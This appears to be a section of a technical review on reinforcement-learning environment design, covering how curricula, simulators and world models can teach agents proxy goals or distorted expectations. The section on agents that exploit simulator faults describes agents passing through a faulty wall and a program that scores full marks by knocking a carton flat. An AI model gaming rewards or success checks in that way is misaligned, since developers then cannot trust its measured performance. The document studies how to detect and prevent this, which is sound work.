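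*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. Its example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. A designer may train the car on many icy roads because it drives badly on them. The car then learns to drive as if ice were common, and goes too slowly in good weather.

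Let *P*(θ) be the designer's probability of choosing level θ, and let *P̄*(θ) be the level's true probability. After a history τ, Bayes' rule gives the training odds

*P*(θ | τ) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(τ | θ)

and the true odds follow from the same formula with *P̄*(θ) in place of *P*(θ). The shift is harmful if, for some history, the policy with the highest expected return under the training odds differs from the one with the highest expected return under the true odds.

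Suppose 5% of real roads are icy but the designer makes 50% of training roads icy, and roadside frost is ten times as likely when the road is icy. When the car passes frost on a real road, the probability of ice is about 34%, but the car has been trained as if it were 91%. If the car could see the ice itself, the probability would be 100% either way, so the changed frequency would do no harm as long as the designer gave every condition that occurs in reality some chance of appearing in training.

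A small shift in how often each option is correct can reverse the best choice. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms and then eat an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct in 70% of levels. A correct apple gave a reward of 3, and a correct banana gave 10. Always eating the banana is best, with an average return of 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple, but the apple becomes better once it is correct in more than 77% of levels. Robust level replay kept changing how often each fruit was correct, and its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomization.

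A designer can also change what a visible cue means. In a task from *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025), pushing a box earned a reward whenever the box was yellow. Designers that could recolor the box broke this link, so the agent could no longer tell from its color when to push, and training failed to converge. Versions of these designers that preserved the link trained agents successfully, and those agents outperformed ones trained directly on the target task.

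### Practicing on rare conditions with the true odds

The simplest correction is to draw hidden conditions at their true rates and let the designer choose everything else. This worked in the fruit task, where the designer could still vary the rooms and the hidden condition mattered only at the last step. The drawback in the icy road example is that the car rarely gets to practice on ice.

Jiang and colleagues developed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) to avoid this drawback. It works like robust level replay, but changes how the agent learns from a replayed level:

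1. The designer picks a level with high estimated regret, which may contain far more ice than usual.
2. At each step, the algorithm calculates the odds of each hidden condition from the true frequencies and the history so far.
3. It copies the current state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden conditions there according to these odds.
4. The agent's action in the second simulator produces a reward and a next state, and the algorithm uses these to update the policy and the level's score.

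The designer's level thus determines which situations the car practices in, and the true odds determine what it learns to expect there. In the team's driving experiment, about 6% of track tiles were icy on average, but the rate varied from track to track. If 10 of the first 20 tiles were icy, the expected rate for the rest of the track rose to about 31%.

The researchers trained cars for 5 million steps and tested them on longer tracks modeled on Formula One circuits, with these average returns:

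| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust level replay | Replay with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in reality | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR performed as well as the simpler correction at realistic ice levels, so the extra practice did not make the car too cautious. At 40% ice, it scored twice as high as the next best method. Its lead was statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80%, although no method performed well at the two highest rates.

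Ordinary level replay erred in the opposite direction from the self-driving example. It trained the car on tracks with less ice than domain randomization did, probably because clear tracks allow higher returns, which raise the regret estimates. Developers therefore cannot assume that a regret-based designer will over-sample the dangerous condition.

### Correcting the goal without distorting the odds

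Regret-based design is supposed to correct a wrong goal by over-sampling rare levels, but this also makes those levels more common in training than in deployment. The mismatch is not a problem in the cheese mazes, because the mouse can see where the cheese is. But suppose that the mouse sees only adjacent squares, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of deployment levels. Going to the corner first is then usually sensible even for a mouse that wants the cheese, so the sign of the proxy goal is staying there after finding no cheese. A designer that mostly put the cheese elsewhere could teach the mouse to skip the corner altogether, which would be a mistake in deployment.

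SAMPLR's correction should resolve this conflict. At the start of an episode, the updates would use the true 99%, so the mouse would still learn to check the corner first. If it found the corner empty, its history would rule out the usual level, and the over-sampled mazes would give it plenty of practice at searching elsewhere. This prediction follows from how the method works, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it on a proxy goal.

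The correction requires a simulator that can return to any state. Developers also have to know how often the hidden conditions occur, though they don't need frequencies for visible features such as the cheese's position in the original mazes. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating unknown frequencies from real samples, but a condition that occurs once in 1,000 cases would appear only about three times in 3,000 samples. Finally, the designer must keep giving every real condition some chance of appearing. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximizing designer may not, since it can put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret.

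Even if the frequencies are accurate, the corrected policy is optimal only for those frequencies. Theorem 2 covers any change in how common the levels are, but it assumes that nothing relevant is hidden from the agent. If icy roads become more common after deployment and the car still cannot see the ice, its policy may no longer be optimal.

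## Hand-built simulators and transfer to the real world

A warehouse robot cannot practice in millions of real warehouses, so its training levels have to be designed in a simulator. Policies trained in simulators now often succeed on real robots, and some were trained on levels chosen by an algorithm. But none of those algorithms scored levels by regret, and the tests measured the robots' skill rather than their goals. Even a simulator that reproduces a robot's movements almost perfectly can lack the feature that distinguishes the true goal from a proxy.

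### What the simulator has to provide

A designer needs parameters it can adjust. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes each training terrain for four-legged robots by eight numbers, such as the slope of the ground and the height of the stairs. A designer can set these numbers from scratch, as PAIRED does, or change them slightly, as ACCEL does. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) offers less to adjust, because its levels are about 100,000 traffic scenes from a dataset of real driving, each specified only by an identification number. Level replay works with such a collection but can only select scenes that were recorded.

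New levels also have to load quickly, because a designer discards many of those it tries. Gilewicz and colleagues place 256 terrains side by side in one simulated arena, with 32 copies of the robot on each, and can replace all the terrains without rebuilding the physics model. Scoring levels takes simulation time too. In their tests, designers that kept a buffer of levels used a fifth to a quarter of their steps on episodes that did not train the robot.

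Fast simulators make this practical. Rutherford and colleagues note that running simulations on GPUs and similar chips has made training hundreds or thousands of times faster. In *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated wheeled robot reached a 100% success rate in navigation training after about 17 seconds on one GPU.

The levels should also be solvable, or the designer should at least be able to recognize those that are not. Gilewicz and colleagues chose terrain ranges that were neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for one robot, then used the same ranges, scaled for size, for four others. At full difficulty, the best training method succeeded on about 43% of random terrains with the original robot, 19% with the second and at most 5% with the other three. Without knowing which of the failed terrains are impossible, a designer cannot tell whether regret on a given one is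 at its highest or zero.

Finally, the simulator must include a level similar to each real situation that matters. This is the hardest requirement to check, since nobody has a list of those situations. Jiang warns that open-ended real environments vary in many ways that a simulator may not fully cover.

### From randomized images to a robot hand

Robotics researchers first randomized simulators to cope with the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the real world. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained vision systems for robots on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hoped that, with enough variety, the network would handle real images like one more variation of the simulated ones.

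*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to physics by varying the simulator's dynamics while a robotic arm learned to push an object to a target. The policy performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation, without any training on the hardware, and tolerated significant calibration errors.

Adding even one source of variation to a simulator could improve transfer to a real robot. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a policy that had learned in a simulator to pick up a box and place it elsewhere succeeded in two of five attempts on a real robot. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five. *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) varied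 both the appearance and the physics of a simulated maze game. The robot still needed some fine-tuning on the real game, but much less than without the variation.

People chose the ranges in this early work. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges of the simulator's parameters as the policy improves. People still decided which parameters to include. After training only in simulation, the policy solved a real Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. The policy had a memory and showed clear signs of learning, during a test, how its current environment behaved.

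Automatic domain randomization is a form of level design, since the agent's results determine what it trains on next. But it does not compare the agent's performance with the best possible return. If the agent performs well at the true goal in every level within the current ranges, the algorithm widens them. This can reveal a proxy goal only if the wider ranges happen to contain a level that distinguishes it from the true goal.

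### Level designers tested on real robots

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Environment as Policy*, trained one network to fly a racing drone and another to design its tracks. The designer adjusted 100 simulated tracks in small steps, moving a gate by at most 1 m along each horizontal axis and 20 cm vertically and turning it by at most 6 degrees. It earned its full reward for tracks that were harder than about half of the others but not among the hardest tenth. The researchers chose all these limits. They also reset a track whenever the drone failed it completely in three consecutive evaluations, because the designer sometimes got stuck on impossible tracks.

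The trained drone completed every test run on six unfamiliar tracks in a realistic simulator, while a drone trained on randomly moved gates could fly only two of them. The first drone also flew nine laps of each real track without a failure. The physical test was easier than an ordinary flight in one respect, because a motion-capture system gave the drone its precise position.

Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), in *ADEPT*, gave a wheeled robot a harder test outdoors. For training, they used a generative network to blend existing off-road terrains into new ones, giving more weight to terrains where the robot's success rate was close to a target. They considered scoring terrains by regret but preferred the success rate because it takes little computation and has worked well in similar tasks. They also randomized friction, gravity, mass, outside forces and sensor noise.

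In simulated tests, the robot reached its goal in 87% of runs, compared with 67% when the designer could only select from natural terrains and 43% when it adjusted a hand-built terrain generator. A real robot then made three trips of about 1.3 km each. On one trip, a person had to intervene at a sharp turn by a road crossing. Three trips are too few to compare with the simulated 87%, and no other method was tested on the same routes.

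*Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a navigation study, is the closest case that does use regret. Its designer maximizes the gap in return between two agents, as PAIRED does, and generates obstacle courses with a network trained on realistic ones. The agent reached its goal on about 82% of test courses, a success rate 6.8% higher than with an earlier automatic curriculum. However, the "real" courses came from a benchmark's course generator, and the study did not use a physical robot.

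Nobody appears to have published a test of a regret-based level designer on real hardware yet. Researchers have physically tested the related maximin approach. In *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021), policies trained for the worst-case reward outperformed the alternatives on physical systems, but their forceful corrections made them sensitive to small delays, and a real pendulum began to chatter.

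Simulated versions of commercial and research robots give some idea of what regret-based designers could add. Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 training methods on five four-legged robots, with five runs per method and robot. These are the success rates, in percent, of six of the methods on types of terrain that were not in training:

| Training method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
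| Uniformly random terrain | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Random terrain of mixed difficulty | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| Hand-designed difficulty ladder | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |
| Robust level replay | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |

ACCEL did better than uniformly random terrain on every robot, but much of its advantage probably came from starting with easy terrain. Mixing easy and hard random terrain closed most of the gap on three of the robots. The difficulty ladder, which moves a robot to harder terrain when at least half of its copies succeed, did slightly better than ACCEL on the same three. Selecting levels by regret therefore adds little where levels vary mainly in difficulty and people can already rank them by it. None of these tests included a proxy goal,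 which a ranking by difficulty may not expose.

Results in driving were better, though they also came from a simulator. Koprulu and colleagues used level replay with several different scores and reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with domain randomization. They also reduced training time by 77%.

### Simulators rebuilt from real places

In an approach called real-to-sim-to-real, some recent projects build a simulator from recordings of the place where the robot will work, train the robot in the simulator, and then return it to the real place. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how the company records a robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. Its software then varies the objects' positions, the clutter, the lighting and other visual details, the physics, the robot's state and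 the camera angle.

World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked on several kinds of robots, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware and under what conditions they would fail. For level design, the predictions matter more than the transfer, because a level designer helps only if the levels where an agent fails in simulation resemble the situations where it would fail in reality.

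Other projects measure one part of the gap. *EIDA* (2026) describes a method that learns how a particular robot responds to movement commands and includes those responses in its navigation training, which helped in tests on a physical four-legged robot. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) draws training routes from maps of irregular ground, because robots can adapt too closely to the repeated patterns of terrain built from a few parameters. On the hardest terrain, this method improved the success rate by 18.5% over a handcrafted curriculum.

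Training in simulation no longer has to produce worse results than training on real data. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) compared the two in more than 50 hours of indoor tests with a wheeled robot and a drone. The navigation policy trained entirely in simulation matched or outperformed the one trained on real data.

### How the reality gap weakens the guarantee

Theorem 2 limits an agent's regret only in levels that the simulator can produce. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, extends the guarantee to a real situation that differs slightly from one of those levels. Suppose the level and the real situation have the same starting state and the same rewards, each between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent can see everything relevant. Let *d* be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulator's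 and the real world's probability distributions for the next state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Roughly, *d* = 0.001 means that the simulator gets one step in a thousand wrong.

The bound takes three steps to derive:

1. The return from any state onward is at most 1/(1 − γ). Getting the next state wrong with probability *d* therefore changes the expected return from the current step by at most γ*d*/(1 − γ).
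2. This error can occur at every step, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). A policy's return in reality therefore differs from its return in the simulator by at most γ*d*/(1 − γ)².
3. Regret is the difference between two returns, the best possible one and the agent's. In reality, the best possible return may be higher than in the simulator by this amount, and the agent's return may be lower by the same amount.

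Together, these steps give

regret in reality ≤ regret in the simulator + 2γ*d*/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. Suppose training has reduced the agent's largest regret in the simulator to 2:

| Error per step, *d* | Regret added by the reality gap | Largest possible regret in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | About 4 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | About 22 |
| 0.005 | 99 | 100, so the bound guarantees nothing |

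Longer tasks need more accurate simulators. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and an error of 0.001 adds 0.18, or 1.8% of that maximum. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the same error adds almost 20% of it.

Dynamics randomization can tighten the bound, because a wider range of physical settings is more likely to include one close to reality. *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2020) states the underlying assumption that, for a given task, some parameter values make the simulator match reality well enough. But the agent may not be able to see which setting applies, and hidden physical parameters can cause irreducible regret.

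For most physics simulators, this bound is far too pessimistic to be useful. If a simulator always predicts one exact position and the real robot ends up a millimeter away, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the robot had ended up in another room. Real robots can often correct such small errors, which is why the arm and the drone did so much better than the bound suggests. A bound based on physical distance would be more realistic, but it would have to assume that small differences in position cause only small differences in return, which is false at the edge of a staircase.

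### Accurate physics with a missing feature

The lemma compares a real situation with a level that has the same layout. If no such level exists, accurate physics does not help. For example, a small robot might train in a simulator that models its wheels and motors perfectly but always puts cheese in the top-left corner of the maze, and then hunt for cheese in real mazes. The guarantee carries over in full to real mazes with the cheese in that corner, where *d* is 0, but it does not cover any others.

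Randomizing the physics would not fill this gap. With ten settings each for friction, motor strength and weight, the simulator could produce 1,000 versions of every maze, but the cheese would be in the corner in all of them, so none would be a distinguishing level. A regret-maximizing designer could still find slippery floors where the robot struggles to reach the corner, and training on those would make the robot better at pursuing the proxy goal.

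The same can happen in a detailed simulator. Gilewicz and colleagues vary eight properties of the terrain, but they draw the robots' movement commands only from the forward half of the available range. A robot that walked forward even when commanded to walk backward would do just as well in training, and no combination of slopes, stairs and gaps could reveal the mistake. This omission is easy to notice and fix, which makes it less worrying than one that nobody notices.

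Rebuilding a real place also reproduces its coincidences, so it does not solve the problem by itself. If every demonstration shows a robot putting a cup on a blue mat in the middle of a table, "put the cup on the blue mat" and "put the cup in the middle of the table" both fit the demonstrations equally well until someone moves the mat. World Labs varies object positions as well as physics, so its approach could produce levels that separate the two goals, but people still decide what can move separately.

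Successful transfer is not evidence against a proxy goal either. A robot that aims for the middle of the table rather than the mat will do well in simulation and on hardware as long as the mat is also in the middle in the real tests. Only a real test with the mat somewhere else could reveal the proxy.

### Agents that exploit simulator faults

Peng and colleagues observe that what an agent learns in simulation is often specific to that simulator. Sometimes the agent relies on a physical effect that does not exist outside the simulator. Regret-based design could make this worse, because a simulator fault can raise the best return possible in a level.

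Suppose a simulated wall has a faulty collision check, so a mouse that hits it at the right angle passes through. The cheese is twenty steps away around the wall and three steps away through it. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that walks around the wall earns 0.14, the best return possible in a real maze. The best return in the simulator is 0.81, so this mouse's regret is 0.67. A designer that could compute regret exactly would keep supplying mazes with faulty walls until the mouse learned to run into them. A designer that uses the agent's best return so far would start supplying them once the mouse had passed through a wall by accident.

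The simulation lemma does not rule this out, because *d* has to cover the worst state, and the error at the faulty wall is 1. Developers who measured the simulator's accuracy only on ordinary routes would find a much smaller error and might trust the guarantee when they should not.

The test for success can also be flawed. *RESET* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds a simulated world from a single demonstration of a task. In one task, a program that knocked a carton flat scored 100% on a success test based on the written description "carton on box", but 0% on a test that was derived from the demonstration and required the carton to be upright.

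One precaution is to randomize the simulator's dynamics, which makes a trick less reliable if it works only under particular physical settings. A simpler simulator may also offer less to exploit. Wang, Qian and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simplified motion models reduce overfitting to simulated dynamics. Their own policies, trained with simple motion in a flat plane, ran on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots without further training. Yu and colleagues trained their robot in one simulator and tested it in another, which can reveal tricks that depend on a fault in only one of them. World Labs runs the same sequence of actions in simulation and on the real robot and compares the results, though this checks only the situations that the sequence reaches.

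Developers can also look for behavior unlike anything in real data. Koprulu and colleagues scored traffic scenes by how far the simulated cars' paths or actions departed from the recorded ones. They found that driving for the highest reward differed from driving realistically. Unusual driving may be harmless or even better than human driving, but a designer could use such scores to choose scenes for people to inspect.

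### Tying generated levels to real examples

A simulator with many parameters can generate mostly nonsensical levels. In 2024, Samuel Garcin and colleagues developed data-regularized environment design (DRED) to keep generated levels close to a set of examples. Their research group, Agents Lab, explains the reasoning in *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Even in simple grid worlds and arcade-style games, an agent may need more than 10,000 training levels before it does as well in new levels as in familiar ones, and collecting that many realistic levels is often too expensive.

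DRED works in three stages:

1. Developers collect a limited set of realistic levels.
2. A generative network learns to approximate the distribution that these levels came from. It creates new levels by interpolating between pairs of examples in its internal representation.
3. The agent trains on a mixture of examples and generated levels. The share of generated levels starts low, because they do the most harm early in training, and then rises.

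The group illustrates the method with an agent that searches for a cave's exit and can see only part of its surroundings. In the example caves, plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside, so a good agent heads for the plants. An unrestricted designer might put lava next to the exit because such caves are harder, and the agent would then learn to search in the wrong places.

In the group's tests on new levels from the same distribution, agents trained with DRED outperformed agents trained only on the example levels. Robust level replay and ACCEL did poorly on both the examples and the new levels, even when their buffers started with the examples, because their levels soon drifted from the realistic ones. On harder levels that followed the same rules but came from slightly different distributions, DRED did two to three times as well as the next best method.

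Agents Lab also questions whether minimax regret explains good results in new levels. An agent that trains on a finite set of levels can learn to recognize each one and memorize its best route. It then has no regret in any of them, so it satisfies minimax regret over that set, but it may fail in a new level. A more general rule, such as following a trail of blue tiles to the goal, may take a few extra steps in training and yet work everywhere. Low regret in a buffer of stored levels is therefore much weaker evidence than low regret over the whole level space. This does not contradict Theorem 2, which covers only deployment levels from the level space.

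Staying close to real examples can leave goal misgeneralization undetected. Suppose the cave agent has learned to seek plants for their own sake and stops when it reaches them. If the exit is beside the plants in every example, interpolation will tend to keep it there, and the generated levels will rarely expose the mistake. ACCEL might separate the plants from the exit, which Garcin and colleagues would count as a harmful shift in distribution and Abdel Sadek and colleagues as a distinguishing level. Both would be right, because training in that cave can correct the agent's goal while also distorting its expectations.

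A few unusual examples might be enough to reconcile the two aims. If the collection includes some caves where the plants and the exit are apart, the generative network could produce more of them, much as ACCEL multiplied rare distinguishing mazes by editing them. The network would also have to keep generating such caves rather than leave them out as exceptions. Garcin and colleagues did not test DRED on a proxy goal.

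## Learned world models as a source of levels

A hand-built simulator can vary only what its developers programmed. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action, so an agent can train inside its predictions even where no simulator exists. Level replay already works inside small world models, and the largest ones generate explorable worlds from a line of text. But if the true goal and a proxy goal agree throughout the recordings, the world model can learn the same ambiguity as the agent.

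### How an agent trains inside predictions

Each step of a recording contains an observation, such as a video frame, the action that followed, the reward and the next observation. Training adjusts the world model to reduce the error in its predictions. The finished model can then generate new episodes, called rollouts:

1. The rollout starts from an observation, usually one from the recordings.
2. The agent's policy chooses an action.
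3. The model predicts the next observation and the reward, and often whether the episode has ended.
4. The predicted observation becomes the current one, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The agent learns from these rollouts as it would from real episodes, an approach that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2018. Errors build up because the model bases each prediction on the previous one. If every step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, a 15-step rollout has about a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-step rollout has about a 63% chance.

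### Level replay inside a world model

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, combined a world model with prioritized level replay. They believe their method, IMAC, is the first example of open-ended learning in a learned world model. They tested it on seven games from Procgen, the collection of arcade-style games that includes CoinRun. For each game, the method works as follows:

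1. Agents record 1 million transitions (single steps of play) in 200 levels. A third come from expert agents, a third from agents about half as good, and a third from random actions.
2. A diffusion model learns to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in stages, and this one uses five stages for each frame of 64 by 64 pixels.
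3. A separate network learns to predict rewards and the ends of episodes. It has ten output heads, each making its own prediction, and the agent receives the average.
4. The researchers freeze both networks, so that only the agent continues to learn.
5. Half of the time, the algorithm tries a random start state from the recordings with a random rollout length between 5 and 22 steps. It saves the pair in a buffer if the score is high enough.
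6. The other half of the time, the agent trains on pairs from the buffer, which holds up to 2,500.

The designer has no walls or coins to place. Its "level" is just a start state and a rollout length, and the world model supplies the rest. The score of a rollout of length *T* is

(1/*T*) Σₜ Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(*k*−*t*) × max(0, δₖ)

where δₖ is again the critic's prediction error at step *k*. This differs slightly from positive value loss, which adds up good and bad surprises before discarding negative totals. Here, a later disappointment cannot cancel an earlier good surprise.

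Güzel and colleagues compared IMAC with six offline methods, which learn a policy directly from the recordings, and with the same world model without the curriculum. The scores are average returns on new levels of the real games, over three training runs:

| Game | Best offline method | World model, random starts and lengths | IMAC | Gain from the curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 16% |
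| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 | 19% |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 | 41% |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 | 17% |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 | 28% |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 33% |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 | 23% |

Without the curriculum, the world model was barely better than the best offline method, and in two games it was slightly worse. Most of IMAC's advantage therefore came from choosing what to practice. The agents were still far from perfect. Reaching the coin in CoinRun earns 10 points, so a score of 6.20 means the agent reached it in roughly 62% of attempts.

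Rollout length also affected performance. In Jumper, agents scored 3.71 with a fixed length of 15 steps and 4.11 with random lengths. After about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, the curriculum began to select longer rollouts, in some games up to 2.4 times as long as random ones. The method needs a lot of compute for such small games. The world model took about 10 hours to train on one GPU, and each agent then took about four days.

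These results measure the agents' skill, not which goal they learned. In unmodified CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, recorded or new, so an agent that had learned only to run right would have scored as well as one that had learned to get the coin.

### Collecting data where the model is wrong

IMAC uses existing recordings. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, instead use automatic design to decide where to collect them. Their method, WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), first explores without any reward. Developers later supply a reward function for any task they choose, and an agent trains on that task inside the world model.

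The method rests on a version of the simulation lemma. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, that the model's internal representation captures everything relevant, and that training finds the best policy according to the model. That policy's regret in a real environment is then at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × (error along the best real policy + error along the best policy in the model)

Each error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, averaged over the situations that the policy visits in the model. The earlier bound for hand-built simulators used the largest error anywhere, but this bound is not affected by errors in situations that neither policy visits.

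Nobody can compute these two averages before the task is known. Rigter and colleagues replace both with the model's error under an exploration policy that seeks out its worst predictions. The resulting bound is looser, but it holds for every reward function. Minimizing the largest such error across all environments therefore limits worst-case regret for all tasks at once. This is the same minimax argument as before, applied to the world model instead of the policy.

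WAKER estimates the world model's error in each environment from imagined rollouts and explores more often in environments where the estimate is high. It then trains the model on the data it collects, which improves the model and changes the estimates. In control tasks with image observations, WAKER outperformed several baselines and produced more robust policies, including in environments outside the training range.

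Like Theorem 2, this guarantee does not depend on knowing the proxy goal. But it assumes that the eventual reward function is exact, while IMAC learns its rewards from data. WAKER also has to collect its data in environments with adjustable parameters. If nothing can move the cheese out of the corner, WAKER cannot collect data on what happens when the cheese is elsewhere.

### What the largest world models offer

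A model trained on one game can generate only that game, but Google DeepMind aims to generate every kind of world with its Genie series. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a model that turns a single image into a playable 3D environment for training and evaluating agents.

Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates worlds from text. According to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, it runs at 20 to 24 frames per second, and its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. Its memory of specific changes lasts up to a minute. Users can alter a running world by text, for example to change the weather or add an object. But WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* reports that the speaker in a Google talk at a game developers' conference said the worlds lose consistency after about one minute.

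Google DeepMind tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, by giving it goals inside Genie 3. The world model did not receive the goals and only simulated the results of the agent's actions. In November 2025, the company reported that SIMA 2, the agent's successor, had also improved itself by practicing in newly generated Genie worlds. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes training agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that using text to change the worlds as they run will let the company train agents in more sophisticated ways.

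The company lists several limitations of Genie 3. Sessions last only minutes, and agents can perform only a limited range of actions. Interactions between several independent agents are hard to model accurately. The model does not reproduce real places exactly, and it often garbles written text unless the prompt includes the words.

Google announced the next version, Genie 4, in October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics, more natural human motion and steering by its Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Only selected testers can use it so far (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details still drift in longer sessions, during navigation and after complex edits (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). It also lists complex interactions and spatial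 accuracy as open problems.

One demonstration combined Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to show a humanoid robot playing checkers. Popular AI points out that such demonstrations do not establish that a robot trained in these worlds would perform as well outside them. The launch also did not include a reproducible benchmark comparing Genie 4's physics with measured motion.

*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists steering video world models among Argon's uses for robot control, with Argon reacting to the predicted video as it unfolds. In another example, Argon built a conventional physics simulation of a pedal-operated trash bin so that a four-legged robot with an arm could practice throwing away cans. A conventional simulation has an advantage for level design because it has explicit positions and settings that a designer can change and reload. Google DeepMind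 suggests that Genie 3's worlds could train autonomous vehicles, but it reports no results for this use.

### Levels that the recordings lack

Neither Güzel and colleagues nor Rigter and colleagues set out to test for proxy goals, so any effect of their methods on goal misgeneralization has to be inferred from how the methods work.

In IMAC, every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts at most 22 steps. If the coin is at the right-hand end in all 200 recorded levels, it is there in every start state too. The world model might misplace a coin by accident, but the designer cannot request this. Replacing the simulator with a world model doesn't add the missing variation in coin position, because the curriculum can only choose among the recorded levels.

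A few distinguishing levels in the recordings would make a difference. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 2 of the 200 levels. At an average of about 5,000 transitions per level, those two levels would supply roughly 10,000 possible start states, four times as many as the buffer holds. IMAC could train the agent on them repeatedly, much as ACCEL multiplied rare mazes by editing them.

Starting in the middle of an episode might also help find levels that most regret estimators miss because the agent never succeeds in them. Some recorded states are only a step or two from the misplaced coin. An agent that starts there and runs right may touch the coin by accident, which produces a positive prediction error and a high score. The designer could then detect the misplaced coin without a solver or a second agent.

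All 10,000 states would still come from two layouts. The world model could memorize those two instead of learning that coins can be anywhere, and the agent might still fail when the coin is in other positions.

Another drawback of short rollouts is that they rely on the critic's prediction for the rest of the return when they stop before the episode ends. If IMAC's critic valued the end wall regardless of the coin, as the critic in the original CoinRun experiment did, an agent that ran past a misplaced coin would still end its rollout with a high predicted return, which would hide the mistake. Rollouts that reach the wall could correct the critic if the reward predictor is accurate there.

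### When the reward predictor learns the proxy

The game's code supplied the reward in the original CoinRun experiment, whereas in IMAC a network estimates the reward from images. Every reward in IMAC's CoinRun data occurs when the agent touches a coin next to the end wall, so a reward for touching the coin and one for reaching the wall fit the data almost equally well. Goal misgeneralization can then happen twice, first in the reward predictor and then in the agent.

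Suppose that a world model does generate a level with the coin halfway along, where the episode ends once the agent gets the coin or reaches the wall. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the regret that a perfect designer would calculate inside the world model depends on what the reward predictor has learned:

| The predictor rewards | Regret of an agent that goes to the coin | Regret of an agent that runs to the wall |
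| --- | --- | --- |
| The coin | 0 | 1 |
| The wall | 1 | 0 |

In the second case, the level still distinguishes the two goals, but it favors the wrong one. The designer would keep supplying such levels to an agent that pursued the coin until the agent learned to ignore the coin, and better level design would make this problem worse.

The predictor may be less prone to the error than the agent because it learns from labeled examples. Random play could provide many recordings of an agent stopping just short of the coin and getting no reward, and the predictor would learn from these that being close is not enough. But it could not learn from them whether the reward comes from reaching the coin or the wall unless some recordings also show an agent at the wall with no coin in reach.

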